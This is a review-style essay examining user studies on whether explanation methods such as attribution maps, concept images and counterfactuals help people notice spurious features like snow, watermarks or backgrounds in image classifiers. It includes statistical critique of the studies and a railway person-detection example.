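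The task measured only whether people noticed the model's rule. A participant can learn that the model labels snowy pictures "wolf" without thinking that this is a bad way to recognise wolves. The task also gave participants a lot of help. The instructions explained that the AI made mistakes and asked participants to work out its behaviour. If the model went by the background alone and was wrong half the time, background and animal were unrelated in the pictures people studied, which makes it much easier to tell which one the model used than it would be with a random sample of the training data.

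Maps also helped in a second task, in which the model sorted leaves into two plant families. The plain gradient maps, which had been among the least useful in the wolf task, did best. Colin and colleagues suspect that such maps break up a large area like snow into scattered dots but work well for fine details such as veins. In a third task, with 241 participants and a model that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, none of the maps helped.

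Colin and colleagues found that the maps in the fox task were no less accurate than the others on a standard test, which deletes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's output falls. Across the tasks, the maps that did best on this test were not the most useful to people. A more promising explanation than inaccuracy is that the highlighted parts of the two foxes looked much alike. If a map highlights the ears of both, people still don't know what about the ears matters. With only three tasks this remains a hypothesis, but it would explain why maps worked for snow, which looks so different from grass that people can guess the feature from its location.

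Explanations may not help people find even simple biases. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which participants had to identify the features that biased a model trained on artificial images. Participants given concept-based explanations or altered versions of the images did no better than those given no explanations.

### A black border that participants knew about

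Achtibat and colleagues tested whether their concept images help people recognise when a network relies on an artefact, in this case a thick black border around the picture. They trained two networks, only one of which learned to use the border, and produced explanations for pictures with the border. Participants answered yes or no to whether the border had affected the prediction.

The 125 participants came from an online platform and may have known nothing about AI. Each saw only one of five kinds of explanation, with 25 people per group. One kind was concept relevance propagation, which shows heatmaps and concept images, and the others were ordinary attribution maps. The table gives the results for three of the five.

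| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

No group worked without explanations, but the 50% expected from guessing in both columns is a reasonable substitute. Compared with guessing, the concept explanations helped a good deal and integrated gradients hardly helped at all. The test may have been especially hard for integrated gradients, which can't highlight a black border if its baseline is black.

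The second column matters when most models are sound. If one model in ten uses the border and a person judges each model once, at the rates in the table, then with concept relevance propagation she would correctly flag 8.9 of every 100 models and wrongly flag 24.7. About a quarter of the flagged models would be flawed, compared with about 15% for Grad-CAM. Flagging a model would still be a useful reason to test it further, but not to reject it.

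People's confidence didn't indicate whether they were right. Those shown integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although they did little better than chance. The concept explanations were rated the least clear but produced the best results, so choosing a method by evaluators' preferences would have favoured a less effective one.

Everyone in this experiment knew which artefact to look for. The researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the outcome, and that their method's usefulness for unexplored behaviour still needs testing.

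The researchers did find an artefact that no one had planted. The attribution map for an ImageNet picture of a safe was brightest across a horizontal band in the middle, where the picture had a faint watermark. The concept images showed that the network used several internal units to detect the white strokes of written characters. The researchers then searched for other classes in which one of these units mattered, and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. Switching off the units that responded to the watermark made the network less confident, but it still recognised the safe, so it was using both the watermark and the object.

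People who develop explanation methods can evidently use them to find unknown artefacts, as with the horse pictures earlier in this research. Papers that report such finds don't count how often someone looked through explanations and missed an artefact, but a controlled study can.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted artefacts in three image collections: hand X-rays used to estimate bone age group, knee X-rays used to grade arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The artefact was a hospital's text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The researchers classed the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible.

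To confirm that a model relied on an artefact, they used a spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + a) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the artefact, $x + a$ is the same image with it, and $j$ is the class that carried the artefact in training. The score is the probability that adding the artefact changes the model's answer from another class to $j$. A model counted as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

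These thresholds select models in which the artefact alone can decide the answer. In the railway example, the equivalent test would be to paste location A into photographs from other places that the model had labelled safe. The location-only rule would change its answer every time and score 1. The near-and-at-A rule would change its answer only if someone was near the tracks, as in 5% of the training photographs taken elsewhere. It would score 0.05 and count as normal, despite missing everyone on the tracks anywhere but A. The study therefore tests how well people detect a shortcut that overrides the relevant feature, and its results may not apply to a model that needs both.

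Before involving any participants, Adebayo and colleagues measured what the explanations showed. They used three measures:

1. The known-signal measure takes a flawed model and images with the artefact. It compares the explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the artefact. A high value is good.
2. The cause-for-concern measure takes images without the artefact and compares a flawed model's explanations with a normal model's. A high value is bad, because someone who inspects only such images sees nothing unusual.
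3. The false-alarm measure takes images with the artefact and again compares the two models. A high value means that the normal model's explanations look like those of the flawed one. In a variant, the comparison is between the normal model's explanation and the ideal one for the flawed model.

The researchers compare attribution maps using a standard index of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for dog breeds. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network.

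| Measure and artefact | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Normal model against ideal map, tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The flawed models' maps clearly highlighted the tag, but not the blur. However, a highlighted tag is poor evidence of a flaw, because the normal models' maps matched the ideal map for a flawed model almost as closely as the flawed models' maps did, and more closely with the plain gradient (last row). This agrees with what Clark and colleagues later found for watermarks. On hand X-rays, the maps separated the models somewhat better. With integrated gradients, the flawed models scored 0.67 and the normal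 ones 0.46.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that maps of clean images don't reveal an unknown tag. I find these values harder to interpret, because for three of the four methods they are around 0.4. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, that means the maps of flawed and normal models were only weakly similar. Two normal models might differ just as much, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

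*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown artefacts after all, and proposes a way to measure how well any type of explanation does this. Such a measure can show that explanations contain information about a flaw, but finding out whether people notice it still requires an experiment with people.

Concept scores from TCAV had fewer false alarms than the maps. They revealed reliance on the tag or the stripes if the analyst tested that concept, but they did not reveal reliance on the blur. Scores for other concepts, such as finger joints and the wrist, did not indicate a problem. An automatic method could in principle propose concepts the analyst hasn't tested by cutting images into segments. When the researchers tried this, the tag formed its own segment in only 25% of the examples, and the method was ineffective for stripes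 and blur.

Influential training examples had a similar limitation. If the test image contained the artefact, more of a flawed model's top-ranked training images contained it too, but an evaluator would have to choose such a test image and notice the repetition. A common check on these rankings is the share of top-ranked images from the test image's class. That share rose in flawed models, so the check could make an evaluator more confident in a model because of its shortcut.

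### Two hundred people, with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 reported major familiarity with the field, and 99 had little or none. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible artefacts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or just the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

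The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the median for the flawed model was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. With a warning, it was 2 with concept scores, 3 with each of the other two kinds, and again 4 with no explanation. Adebayo and colleagues count only the 2 as a rejection. They conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know about the artefact, and that only concept scores are effective when they do, provided that the artefact is visible.

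SmoothGrad and TCAV explanations may well have conveyed something about the flaw to unwarned participants. The researchers report that the fall in ratings from 4 to 3 in the unwarned groups was statistically significant. Unwarned participants who saw these explanations also rated the flawed model one point below the normal one, whereas people without explanations rated both at 4.

Influential examples, by contrast, also lowered the rating of the normal model to 3, which looks like general scepticism. Participants who were warned but saw no explanations rated the *flawed* model one point higher than the normal one, so medians on a five-point scale can evidently shift by a whole point for reasons unrelated to detection.

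A median of 3 means that at least half of the participants chose the middle of the scale or higher. A railway that installs a system unless its reviewers object would still install the flawed model. If the railway requires a clear recommendation, it would reject the flawed model, but it would also reject the normal model in every warned group except the one with SmoothGrad.

The warning's effect is also less clear than the single rejection suggests. With TCAV, it lowered both medians by one point, from 3 to 2 for the flawed model and from 4 to 3 for the normal one. It may have made people stricter towards every model without making them better at telling good ones from bad. With SmoothGrad, it changed neither median. The full distribution of ratings might show an improvement too subtle to appear in the medians.

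Later authors sometimes cite these results more optimistically. Müller and Klausing list the studies by Adebayo, Colin, Achtibat and their colleagues among the evidence that concept-based explanations help people detect biases. In Adebayo's study, explanations helped only when the artefact was visible and the researchers had warned participants about it. Achtibat's participants knew about the black border, and Colin's experiment used only attribution maps. Müller and Klausing do qualify this by noting that the features in such studies were easy to isolate in a small patch of an image.

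### Studies since 2025

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the comparison between warned and unwarned participants. Recent papers still include user studies, but many of these studies address a different question.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closest to testing whether people can find a planted shortcut from explanations. Its participants reviewed two models that make predictions from concepts people can understand. For one model they saw the ten image patches that best represented each concept, and for the other they saw the concepts in words. They marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant so that the researchers could remove them. The instructions described shortcut learning, gave wolves and snow as an example, and mentioned that the researchers had added some potentially spurious concepts to the second model's list.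 This is a sensible way to repair a model using human judgement, but because participants were told what to look for, the study can't show whether they would have become suspicious on their own.

In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 online participants judged how well visual explanations matched the areas a classifier focused on. The paper describes a flawed dog-sled classifier in which none of the five most important features included a sled, but participants were not asked to decide whether a classifier was sound.

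In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants looked at heatmaps beside pictures with the less important areas masked, and named the object. This is easier when the map highlights the object. If a model relies on the background, an accurate map would leave the background visible and hide the object, so participants would fail to name it. This kind of test can therefore favour maps that conceal a shortcut.

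### When people find the artefact

People did well when the artefact was easy to see and a map could highlight it, as with snow, which fills much of a photograph, or a border, which runs all the way around it. Adebayo and colleagues' blur covers the background, but a map that highlights the background doesn't show whether the model is relying on the blur or on a colour or object there. Knowing about the blur in advance wouldn't have helped much either, because their maps hardly highlighted the blurred area.

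Participants' forewarning ranged from a hint to a complete description. Ribeiro's students knew about spurious correlations from their courses and had to say how the algorithm worked. Colin's participants knew that the model was often wrong. Achtibat's participants only had to decide whether one named artefact mattered. A real evaluator can know about spurious correlations in general, and perhaps have a list of common artefacts, but can't be warned about a specific artefact that hasn't been discovered yet. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much each kind of warning contributes.

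The evaluator also has to see images that contain the artefact. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC had a source tag, so a random sample of ten would include at least one tagged picture 89% of the time. If a hospital's tag appears on 1% of X-rays, a random sample of ten would include a tagged one less than 10% of the time, and the evaluator would need 299 X-rays for a 95% chance of seeing the tag. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an attribution map should also explain the output for the class that the artefact indicates. If a tag indicates that a hand belongs to a child before puberty, a map for "late puberty" may not highlight the tag, even when it is clearly visible.

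## Whether people notice an irrelevant feature used alongside relevant ones

In most of the planted-shortcut experiments, the artefact alone could decide the model's answer. When a model also uses relevant features, an evaluator has less evidence of a fault, because the explanation shows those features as it should and the only sign of a problem is the additional irrelevant one. In an experiment by Müller and Klausing, people's ratings of an AI hardly changed when its explanations included an additional irrelevant feature. But Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, 2022) asked people directly which features a model used, and with two of three kinds of explanation, more than half of them identified the irrelevant features.

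### Concept images that match more or less closely

Müller and Klausing's experiment followed one that Müller reported in 2025. In the earlier study, 33 people without railway experience judged a simulated AI that classified pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. Müller assembled the AI's decisions and explanations by hand so that each kind of explanation could appear with each decision.

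In each of 60 trials, participants saw a picture with the AI's decision and said whether the decision was correct. They then saw a heatmap over the person, which supposedly marked what the AI had attended to, and five concept images, which supposedly showed what it had detected there. They rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100, gave the concept a short label and explained their rating.

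There were five kinds of concept images. If the picture showed somebody walking on the tracks, participants could see:

- precise images, in which everybody was walking on tracks
- generalising images, in which people were doing various things on the tracks
- wrong-action images, in which everybody was standing on the tracks
- wrong-relation images, in which everybody was walking, but not always on the tracks
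- surface-feature images, in which people had only an item of clothing in common, such as blue jeans

The table gives the average ratings. The two columns on the right average over the "dangerous" and "not dangerous" decisions.

| Concept images | All trials | Participant agreed with the decision | Participant disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 62.8 | 89 | 37 |
| Generalising | 54.8 | 77 | 32 |
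| Wrong action | 56.6 | 78 | 35 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | 39.9 | 57 | 22 |
| Surface feature only | 31.9 | 47 | 16 |

The generalising images scored eight points lower than the precise ones, and didn't differ significantly from images that repeated the same mistake five times. Müller had expected the generalising images to do as well as the precise ones. An AI that recognises "being on the tracks" whatever the person is doing there arguably understands the danger better than one that needs the exact action. Participants' written explanations fit the scores. When they commented on precision, they usually wrote that the concept images weren't precise enough, and never that they were too precise. Some marked the AI down because the picture showed a man and the concept images included women or children. Another complaint was that one image with snow didn't fit.

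This experiment doesn't test whether people notice an irrelevant feature used alongside relevant ones, because none of the five kinds of images kept both constant. The surface-feature images come closer to testing whether people notice an irrelevant feature used instead of relevant ones. They got the lowest ratings, which could mean that people recognise an AI that judges danger by a surface feature such as somebody's trousers. However, these images also showed neither a consistent action nor any relation to the tracks, and some participants gave the missing tracks as a reason for their rating. Only 42% of the labels for these images named a surface feature, and some participants just wrote "person" or "man". Participants may have given the AI low ratings for what was missing without noticing what the images had in common.

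The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the decision. A decision they agreed with averaged 47 points when the explanation showed only matching clothes, while one they disagreed with averaged 37 points when the concept images matched perfectly. This is reasonable if the question is how well the AI did its job, and the instructions let participants weigh the decision and the explanation as they liked. But it means a rating can stay fairly high even if the explanation reveals a serious fault.

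### A background that repeats

Müller suspected that participants hadn't known that some imprecision can be good, so Müller and Klausing explained this in an instruction video for the later experiment. Using the recognition of a dog as an example, they said that concept images could match adequately, be too dissimilar, be too similar or not suit the decision. They added that too much similarity raised doubts about whether the AI would recognise other images.

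The 59 participants came from a university's volunteer pool. The AI was again simulated, and the task was the same, except that participants no longer had to write anything. Each of the 128 trials showed a picture of a person near the tracks, a decision and five concept images. Müller and Klausing varied three relevant features (the person's distance from the tracks, facing direction and action) and one irrelevant feature, the background. A varied feature still matched the classified picture in two or three of the five concept images, so varied and retained features differed less than those terms suggest.

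| Feature | Average rating when retained | Average rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants clearly preferred the AI to retain each of the relevant features. For the background, the p-value was .100, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 10% of the time if the background did not affect ratings. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) warns that such a result shows only an absence of evidence for a difference, although researchers often read it as "no effect". A real preference can produce the same p-value if the sample is small or the ratings are noisy.

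To argue that a difference is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the data rule out anything that large in either direction (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). Müller and Klausing didn't run such a test, but their published figures allow a rough version. For the background, the difference of 1.4 points and the test statistic, $F(1,58) = 2.8$, give a standard error of about $1.4/\sqrt{2.8} \approx 0.84$ points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 3.1 points. If differences below 5 points don't matter, a limit Müller and Klausing use elsewhere in their analysis, the average preference was negligible. Ideally, someone would have chosen the limit before seeing the data.

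Participants who took the warning seriously should have rated the AI higher when the background varied. The lower end of the interval indicates that any such preference was at most very small on average, which is the experiment's firmest result.

An average near zero could also come from two groups with opposite preferences, so Müller and Klausing counted how many people rated retained and varied backgrounds at least 5 points apart. Of the 59 people, 14 preferred retained backgrounds, 5 preferred varied ones, and 40 had a difference of less than 5 points. The five may be due to chance. If a person's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to the background, the difference between two averages of 64 ratings has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and somebody with no preference would reach the 5-point limit about 16% of the time. Among 59 such people, four or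 five would seem to prefer varied backgrounds, and as many would seem to prefer retained ones. The 14 who preferred retained backgrounds are harder to explain by chance.

Müller and Klausing's correlations give little support to the idea that these 14 simply like everything to match. People who strongly preferred a retained direction also tended to prefer a retained action ($r = .605$), but the preference for a retained background didn't correlate significantly with any other preference. If small differences in background ratings are mostly noise, though, a real correlation would be hard to detect.

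### Indifferent to overfitting, in favour of shortcuts?

Beyond reporting averages, Müller and Klausing write that participants seemed indifferent to overfitting, by which they mean using an irrelevant feature in addition to relevant ones, and even encouraged shortcut learning. They base this on how the effect of the background changed with the other three features. For each of the eight combinations of retaining or varying those features, they compared ratings for retained and varied backgrounds.

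| Relevant features in the concept images | What a retained background suggests | Preference for a retained background |
|---|---|---|
| All three retained | Use in addition | Not significant (p = .696) |
| Only distance varied | Use in addition to direction and action | Significant (p = .043) |
| Distance and direction varied, action retained | Use in addition to action | Significant (p < .001) |
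| All three varied | Use instead | Not significant (p > .07) |
| The other four combinations | Use in addition to one or two relevant features | Not significant (p > .07) |

In the first row, people gave about the same rating to an AI that seemed to use the background as well as all the relevant features and to one that seemed to use only the relevant features. This supports the claim that people are indifferent to overfitting, although a non-significant difference does not prove that there is no difference.

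The claim about shortcuts has weaker support. If the AI uses the background instead of the relevant features, all three relevant features should vary while the background stays the same. Participants showed no significant preference for a retained background in this case, though one may still exist, since the paper reports only that the p-value was above .07. The preference was strongest when the AI retained the action and the background but not the distance or direction. Such an AI could detect that somebody is walking, and where along the line, but not whether they are on the tracks. Worryingly, participants preferred this AI when it also retained the background. But it still uses action, which is a relevant feature, so it hasn't replaced all the relevant features with the background.

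Participants also didn't rate shortcuts highly. Adding up the main effects gives a rough estimate of the difference between a sound AI, which retains the three relevant features and varies the background, and one that does the opposite:

$$11.6 + 8.2 + 6.2 - 1.4 = 24.6$$

This leaves out some interactions between the features, but the paper reports that the interactions that matter here are weak. An AI that appeared to use only the background therefore scored about 25 points lower than a sound one. Participants lowered their ratings because it no longer used the relevant features, and the repeated background raised them by a few points at most. A railway that chose between the two systems by these ratings would choose the sound one.

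A real shortcut might be harder to detect. In the experiment, an AI that ignored distance always produced concept images with varied distances. In the earlier railway example, however, all five images from the location-only model showed people near the tracks 77% of the time. To an evaluator, the model would then appear to use the irrelevant feature alongside relevant ones, which participants in the experiment didn't penalize.

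### How firm are the interactions?

The differences between the eight combinations come from an analysis of variance, which tests whether each factor, and each combination of factors, affects the average rating. Müller and Klausing included five factors: the four features and whether the participant agreed with the AI. As Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA*, explain, an analysis with $k$ factors contains $2^k - 1$ tests, which makes 31 here. If none of the factors had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be

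$$1 - 0.95^{31} \approx 0.80$$

The effects of distance, direction and action are so strong that the number of tests hardly matters for them. Three interactions involved the background, with much less convincing p-values: .014 for background and distance, .046 for background, action and distance, and .039 for all four features together. None of the three would remain significant under the sequential Bonferroni procedure, one of several corrections that Cramer and colleagues describe. It compares the smallest p-value with .05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with .05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value is too large to pass.

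Cramer and colleagues don't ask for a correction when researchers test only hypotheses specified in advance. Müller and Klausing predicted that people would prefer sameness more strongly for more relevant features, but not that the preference for a retained background would depend on particular combinations of the other features. Leaving out the correction, as they did, is common. In six psychology journals from 2010, Cramer and colleagues found that only about 1% of the articles with an analysis of this kind corrected for the number of tests.

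The three interactions are probably not all due to chance. Fifteen of the 31 tests are of interactions that involve the background. If none of these interactions were real and the tests were independent, three or more of the 15 would be significant only about 4% of the time. So the other features probably affect how people react to a repeated background, but the analysis is poor evidence of which ones.

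The comparisons within the eight combinations have the same problem. Müller and Klausing say that they corrected their pairwise comparisons, but not whether the correction covered all eight combinations together. If it didn't, the threshold for each should be $.05/8 = .00625$. The preference with a p-value below .001 meets that threshold, but the one with a p-value of .043 doesn't.

Even the stronger result depends on a few images. The 128 trials used 64 sets of images, each shown with both decisions, and covered 16 combinations of retained and varied features, so each combination had only four sets. If one of the four sets with a retained background looked more convincing for some other reason, nearly all participants would have reacted to it, and the p-value could be very small even if the background had no effect. Repeating the experiment with new images would settle this better than repeating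 it with more people.

### A rating is not a test of noticing

We cannot tell from equal ratings whether a participant noticed an irrelevant feature. Suppose a participant gives 70 points to an AI whose concept images all show the same background, and 70 points to one whose backgrounds vary. She may not have noticed the repetition, or she may have noticed it but thought it was a coincidence or didn't see it as a fault. She may also have considered it a fault but given the points for a correct decision. Or, as Müller and Klausing suggest, she may have rated how much the background matters to danger rather than whether the AI used it.

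The design made it reasonable to ignore the background. Every set of images appeared once with "dangerous" and once with "not dangerous", so across the 128 trials the AI was right about equally often whether the background was retained or varied. The harm from relying on the background would have come later, at a different railway, and participants had to infer this from the warning about robustness and a toy example with a dog.

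Sixt and colleagues had a similar problem with overall judgements. In their pilot studies, users considered a model fit for deployment even if they knew it was biased. Sixt and colleagues give no numbers, but a favourable verdict evidently doesn't prove that someone missed the bias. Müller and Klausing could have checked whether participants missed the bias or noticed and accepted it by asking them, after the rating, which features the AI had used and whether it should have used them.

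The rating still matters for a railway. If a reviewer notices the repeated background and approves the system anyway, the people on the tracks are no safer than if she had missed it. Whether she noticed matters for improving the review, because pointing out the repetition helps only reviewers who overlooked it.

### Asking which features a model uses

Sixt and colleagues asked about the features themselves. They used Two4Two, a program that generates pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. The relevant feature is the position of one pair of legs, which is moved inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. The program can also vary the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres), its posture and the background colour. Participants don't know these animals beforehand, so they have no prior ideas about how to recognise them.

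The researchers linked two irrelevant features, block shape and colour, to the labels. When the position of the legs was clear, Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly had round ones, while colour was uninformative. When the position of the legs was ambiguous, shape was uninformative, but Peekies were more likely to be blue and Stretchies more likely to be red. The model could therefore improve its predictions by using colour in addition to the legs.

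They then trained a neural network, which got 96.7% of its test pictures right, and changed one feature at a time to see which features it used. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its decisions, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the shape 3.9%. The colour and shape also shifted the model's score in a fairly consistent direction, while the effects of background and posture were essentially random.

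Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation:

1. The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the model's score, from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other. It contained no explanation beyond the model's own output.
2. Counterfactual images showed how a picture would have to change for the model to change its answer. The network was invertible, so the researchers could turn its internal values back into a picture. If $\varphi(x)$ stands for these values and $w$ for the weights that produce the score, the altered picture is $\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x) + \alpha w)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.
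3. Concept images came in rows of five, with the region that belonged to the concept highlighted. An algorithm found the concepts automatically in the network's internal values.

The researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees online, 80 for each kind of explanation. Participants watched three instruction videos, had to pass comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The researchers excluded people whose written answers suggested that they had misunderstood the task or copied text, which left 192: 71 with the baseline, 62 with counterfactuals and 59 with concept images. Participants said whether each of five features was relevant, meaning that the model used it. The table shows the share who said that the model used each feature, calculated from the published accuracies.

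| Feature | Did the model use it? | Baseline grid | Counterfactuals | Concept images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | No | 4.2% | 21.0% | 81.4% |
| Posture | No | 29.6% | 29.0% | 67.8% |
| Accuracy over all five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

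With the grid, 59% of participants found that the model used the colour. Guessing would give 50%, but the same people hardly ever said that the model used the background, so they evidently weren't guessing. With counterfactuals, 82% found that it used the colour, and more people also suspected the background. Both differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, although Sixt and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons in advance. Overall, counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the grid.

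People can therefore notice an irrelevant feature that a model uses in addition to a relevant one. Nearly everybody given the grid or the counterfactuals found the shape. However, this was easier than in Müller and Klausing's experiment because the questions named every feature, so someone who had never thought about colour only had to check it. Participants also did not have to decide whether using the colour was a fault, which is what the railway ratings measure. Those ratings leave open whether people noticed the feature, which this experiment tested.

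The detection rates also depend on how the researchers built the pictures. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) aimed for features that would influence a model but that many people would miss. Of 30 participants who studied a grid of 150 pictures, 83% found the relevant feature, the position of the limbs, while 43% found a colour bias and 47% found a bias in the animal's rotation. These rates would have been different with stronger or weaker correlations, so they are weak evidence of how often people would find a natural irrelevant feature.

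### Why the concept images misled people

Participants who saw concept images did much worse than chance. Four-fifths of them thought that the model used the background, which it didn't, and only a third thought that it used the colour, which it did. Guessing would have produced about 50% in every row, so something about the images, or how people read them, must have misled them.

Their written answers suggest what the problem was. Many expected the highlighting to cover only the part that mattered, such as the legs and the end of the spine. It often covered the whole animal instead, so the relevant feature could have been colour, shape or posture. Attribution maps have the same difficulty when two features occupy the same pixels. Achtibat and colleagues' participants did far better with concept images, but they had to judge a black border, which nothing else in the picture overlapped.

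The concepts may also have been poor. Sixt and colleagues had to adapt the method to their unusual network, and the five concepts they selected correlated only weakly with the network's score (between .21 and .34). The result is therefore a warning about only one method on one network. But it suggests that Müller and Klausing's hand-picked images, in which each feature was deliberately kept or varied, were easier to read than a real method's output would be.

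The answers that Sixt and colleagues counted as correct are also open to some dispute. Changing the animal's bending reversed 3.6% of the model's decisions and changing its rotation about the vertical axis reversed 3.5%, almost as many as the 3.9% for shape. The researchers counted shape as used and posture as unused because only shape had a consistent effect. If a feature counted as used whenever changing it could alter the decision, the model would have used both shape and posture, and the 30% of grid participants who suspected posture would not be entirely wrong.

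### Exceptions as evidence against use

Many participants expected every picture to support a hypothesis. One argued that colour couldn't matter because there were blue Peekies and blue Stretchies, and if it did matter, each animal would have its own colour. Most people who reasoned like this failed to find the colour bias. Others thought in terms of probabilities and reasoned that because a Peeky was more likely to be blue, colour might help the model somewhat, even with exceptions.

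Correct answers can be evidence that a model doesn't rely on an irrelevant feature alone. A single correctly labelled husky on snow, for example, would count against the hypothesis that the wolf classifier used only snow. But correct answers in clear cases don't show that a model ignores the feature, because it may also use a relevant feature that overrides the irrelevant one in those cases. Location affects the weighted-sum railway model's answers in borderline scenes, and an evaluator who judged only by its correct answers in clear scenes would miss this.

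The counterfactual images caused a different mistake. They changed the background by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour and 0.66 for the legs. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they saw no change in the background. Another 21 did see one, and 12 of them concluded that the model used the background, while 9 decided that the change was too small to matter.

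## How evaluators form their judgement, and whether expertise helps

An evaluator who notices the same bridge in every concept image still has to decide what that repetition implies about the model. Her rating can also depend on whether she agrees with the model's decision, how dangerous the scene looks, how convincing the explanation seems, and perhaps the order of the cases. Expertise might protect her from some of these influences, but there is little evidence that it does.

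Most of the relevant experiments test whether people recognise a wrong answer, not whether they recognise a faulty feature. The location-only railway model is right on 95% of the photographs from its own source, but always because of the location. A reviewer who caught every wrong answer would learn only that the model was 95% accurate, which its developers would already know from their own test.

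### Agreement with the decision

Suppose reviewers who always know the right answer rate the location-only model as Müller's participants rated explanations that showed only matching clothes, with an average of 47 points when they agree with the decision and 16 when they disagree. Their average rating on same-source photographs, where the model is right 95% of the time, and on photographs with the correlation reversed, where it is right 5% of the time, would be

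$$0.95 \times 47 + 0.05 \times 16 \approx 45 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.05 \times 47 + 0.95 \times 16 \approx 18$$

Reviewers would be strict on photographs that already expose the model's shortcut and lenient on those that hide it, even though the model and its explanations are equally bad in both cases.

Müller also ran three experiments on person detection, reported in *How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* (2025). Each had 33 new participants, who saw 48 sequences of ten photographs of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI had to find everyone, and red ellipses covered the people it had supposedly found. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100, first on each photograph and then on the whole sequence, and explained the sequence rating in writing.

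When the AI found everybody, the average rating was about 95 in all three experiments. Ratings were no higher when it found fifteen people instead of one, or when the people were hard to see. Many participants started from full marks and subtracted points for mistakes. An evaluator who works like this will mark down a correct decision only if she counts the use of an irrelevant feature as a mistake in itself.

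### Rating the scene instead of the model

People who face a hard question sometimes answer an easier one instead, often without noticing. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. A reviewer judging whether a model's reasoning is sound might instead judge whether the scene is dangerous, or whether the whole system would keep people safe.

Participants in the person-detection experiments had a good reason not to do this, because an instruction video told them that the AI couldn't assess risk and that its only task was to detect people. Even so, the position of a missed person affected their ratings more than anything else Müller examined. The table gives the average ratings for cases where the AI missed a person who was relatively hard to see.

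| Experiment | Missed person on the track, close to the train | Missed person off the track, far away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3 | 81.9 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 80.1 |
| 3 | 44.8 | 84.9 |

These differences are all at least 40 points. By comparison, the average rating in the first experiment was 66.2 when the AI missed people who were hard to see and 53.0 when it missed people in plain sight, a difference of about 13 points. In their written explanations, participants also mentioned people's position more often than any other property of the picture.

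A person close to the train is also larger in the picture, which makes missing them a worse failure of detection, but this can't be the whole explanation. When the AI missed people in plain sight, participants' ratings depended on whether those people were on the track, but distance from the train made no significant difference. In the second experiment, participants rated misses lower than false alarms, but for people and objects off the track, this difference appeared only close to the train. Danger is the most likely reason for both results, although the positions came from different scenes, which may have differed in other ways.

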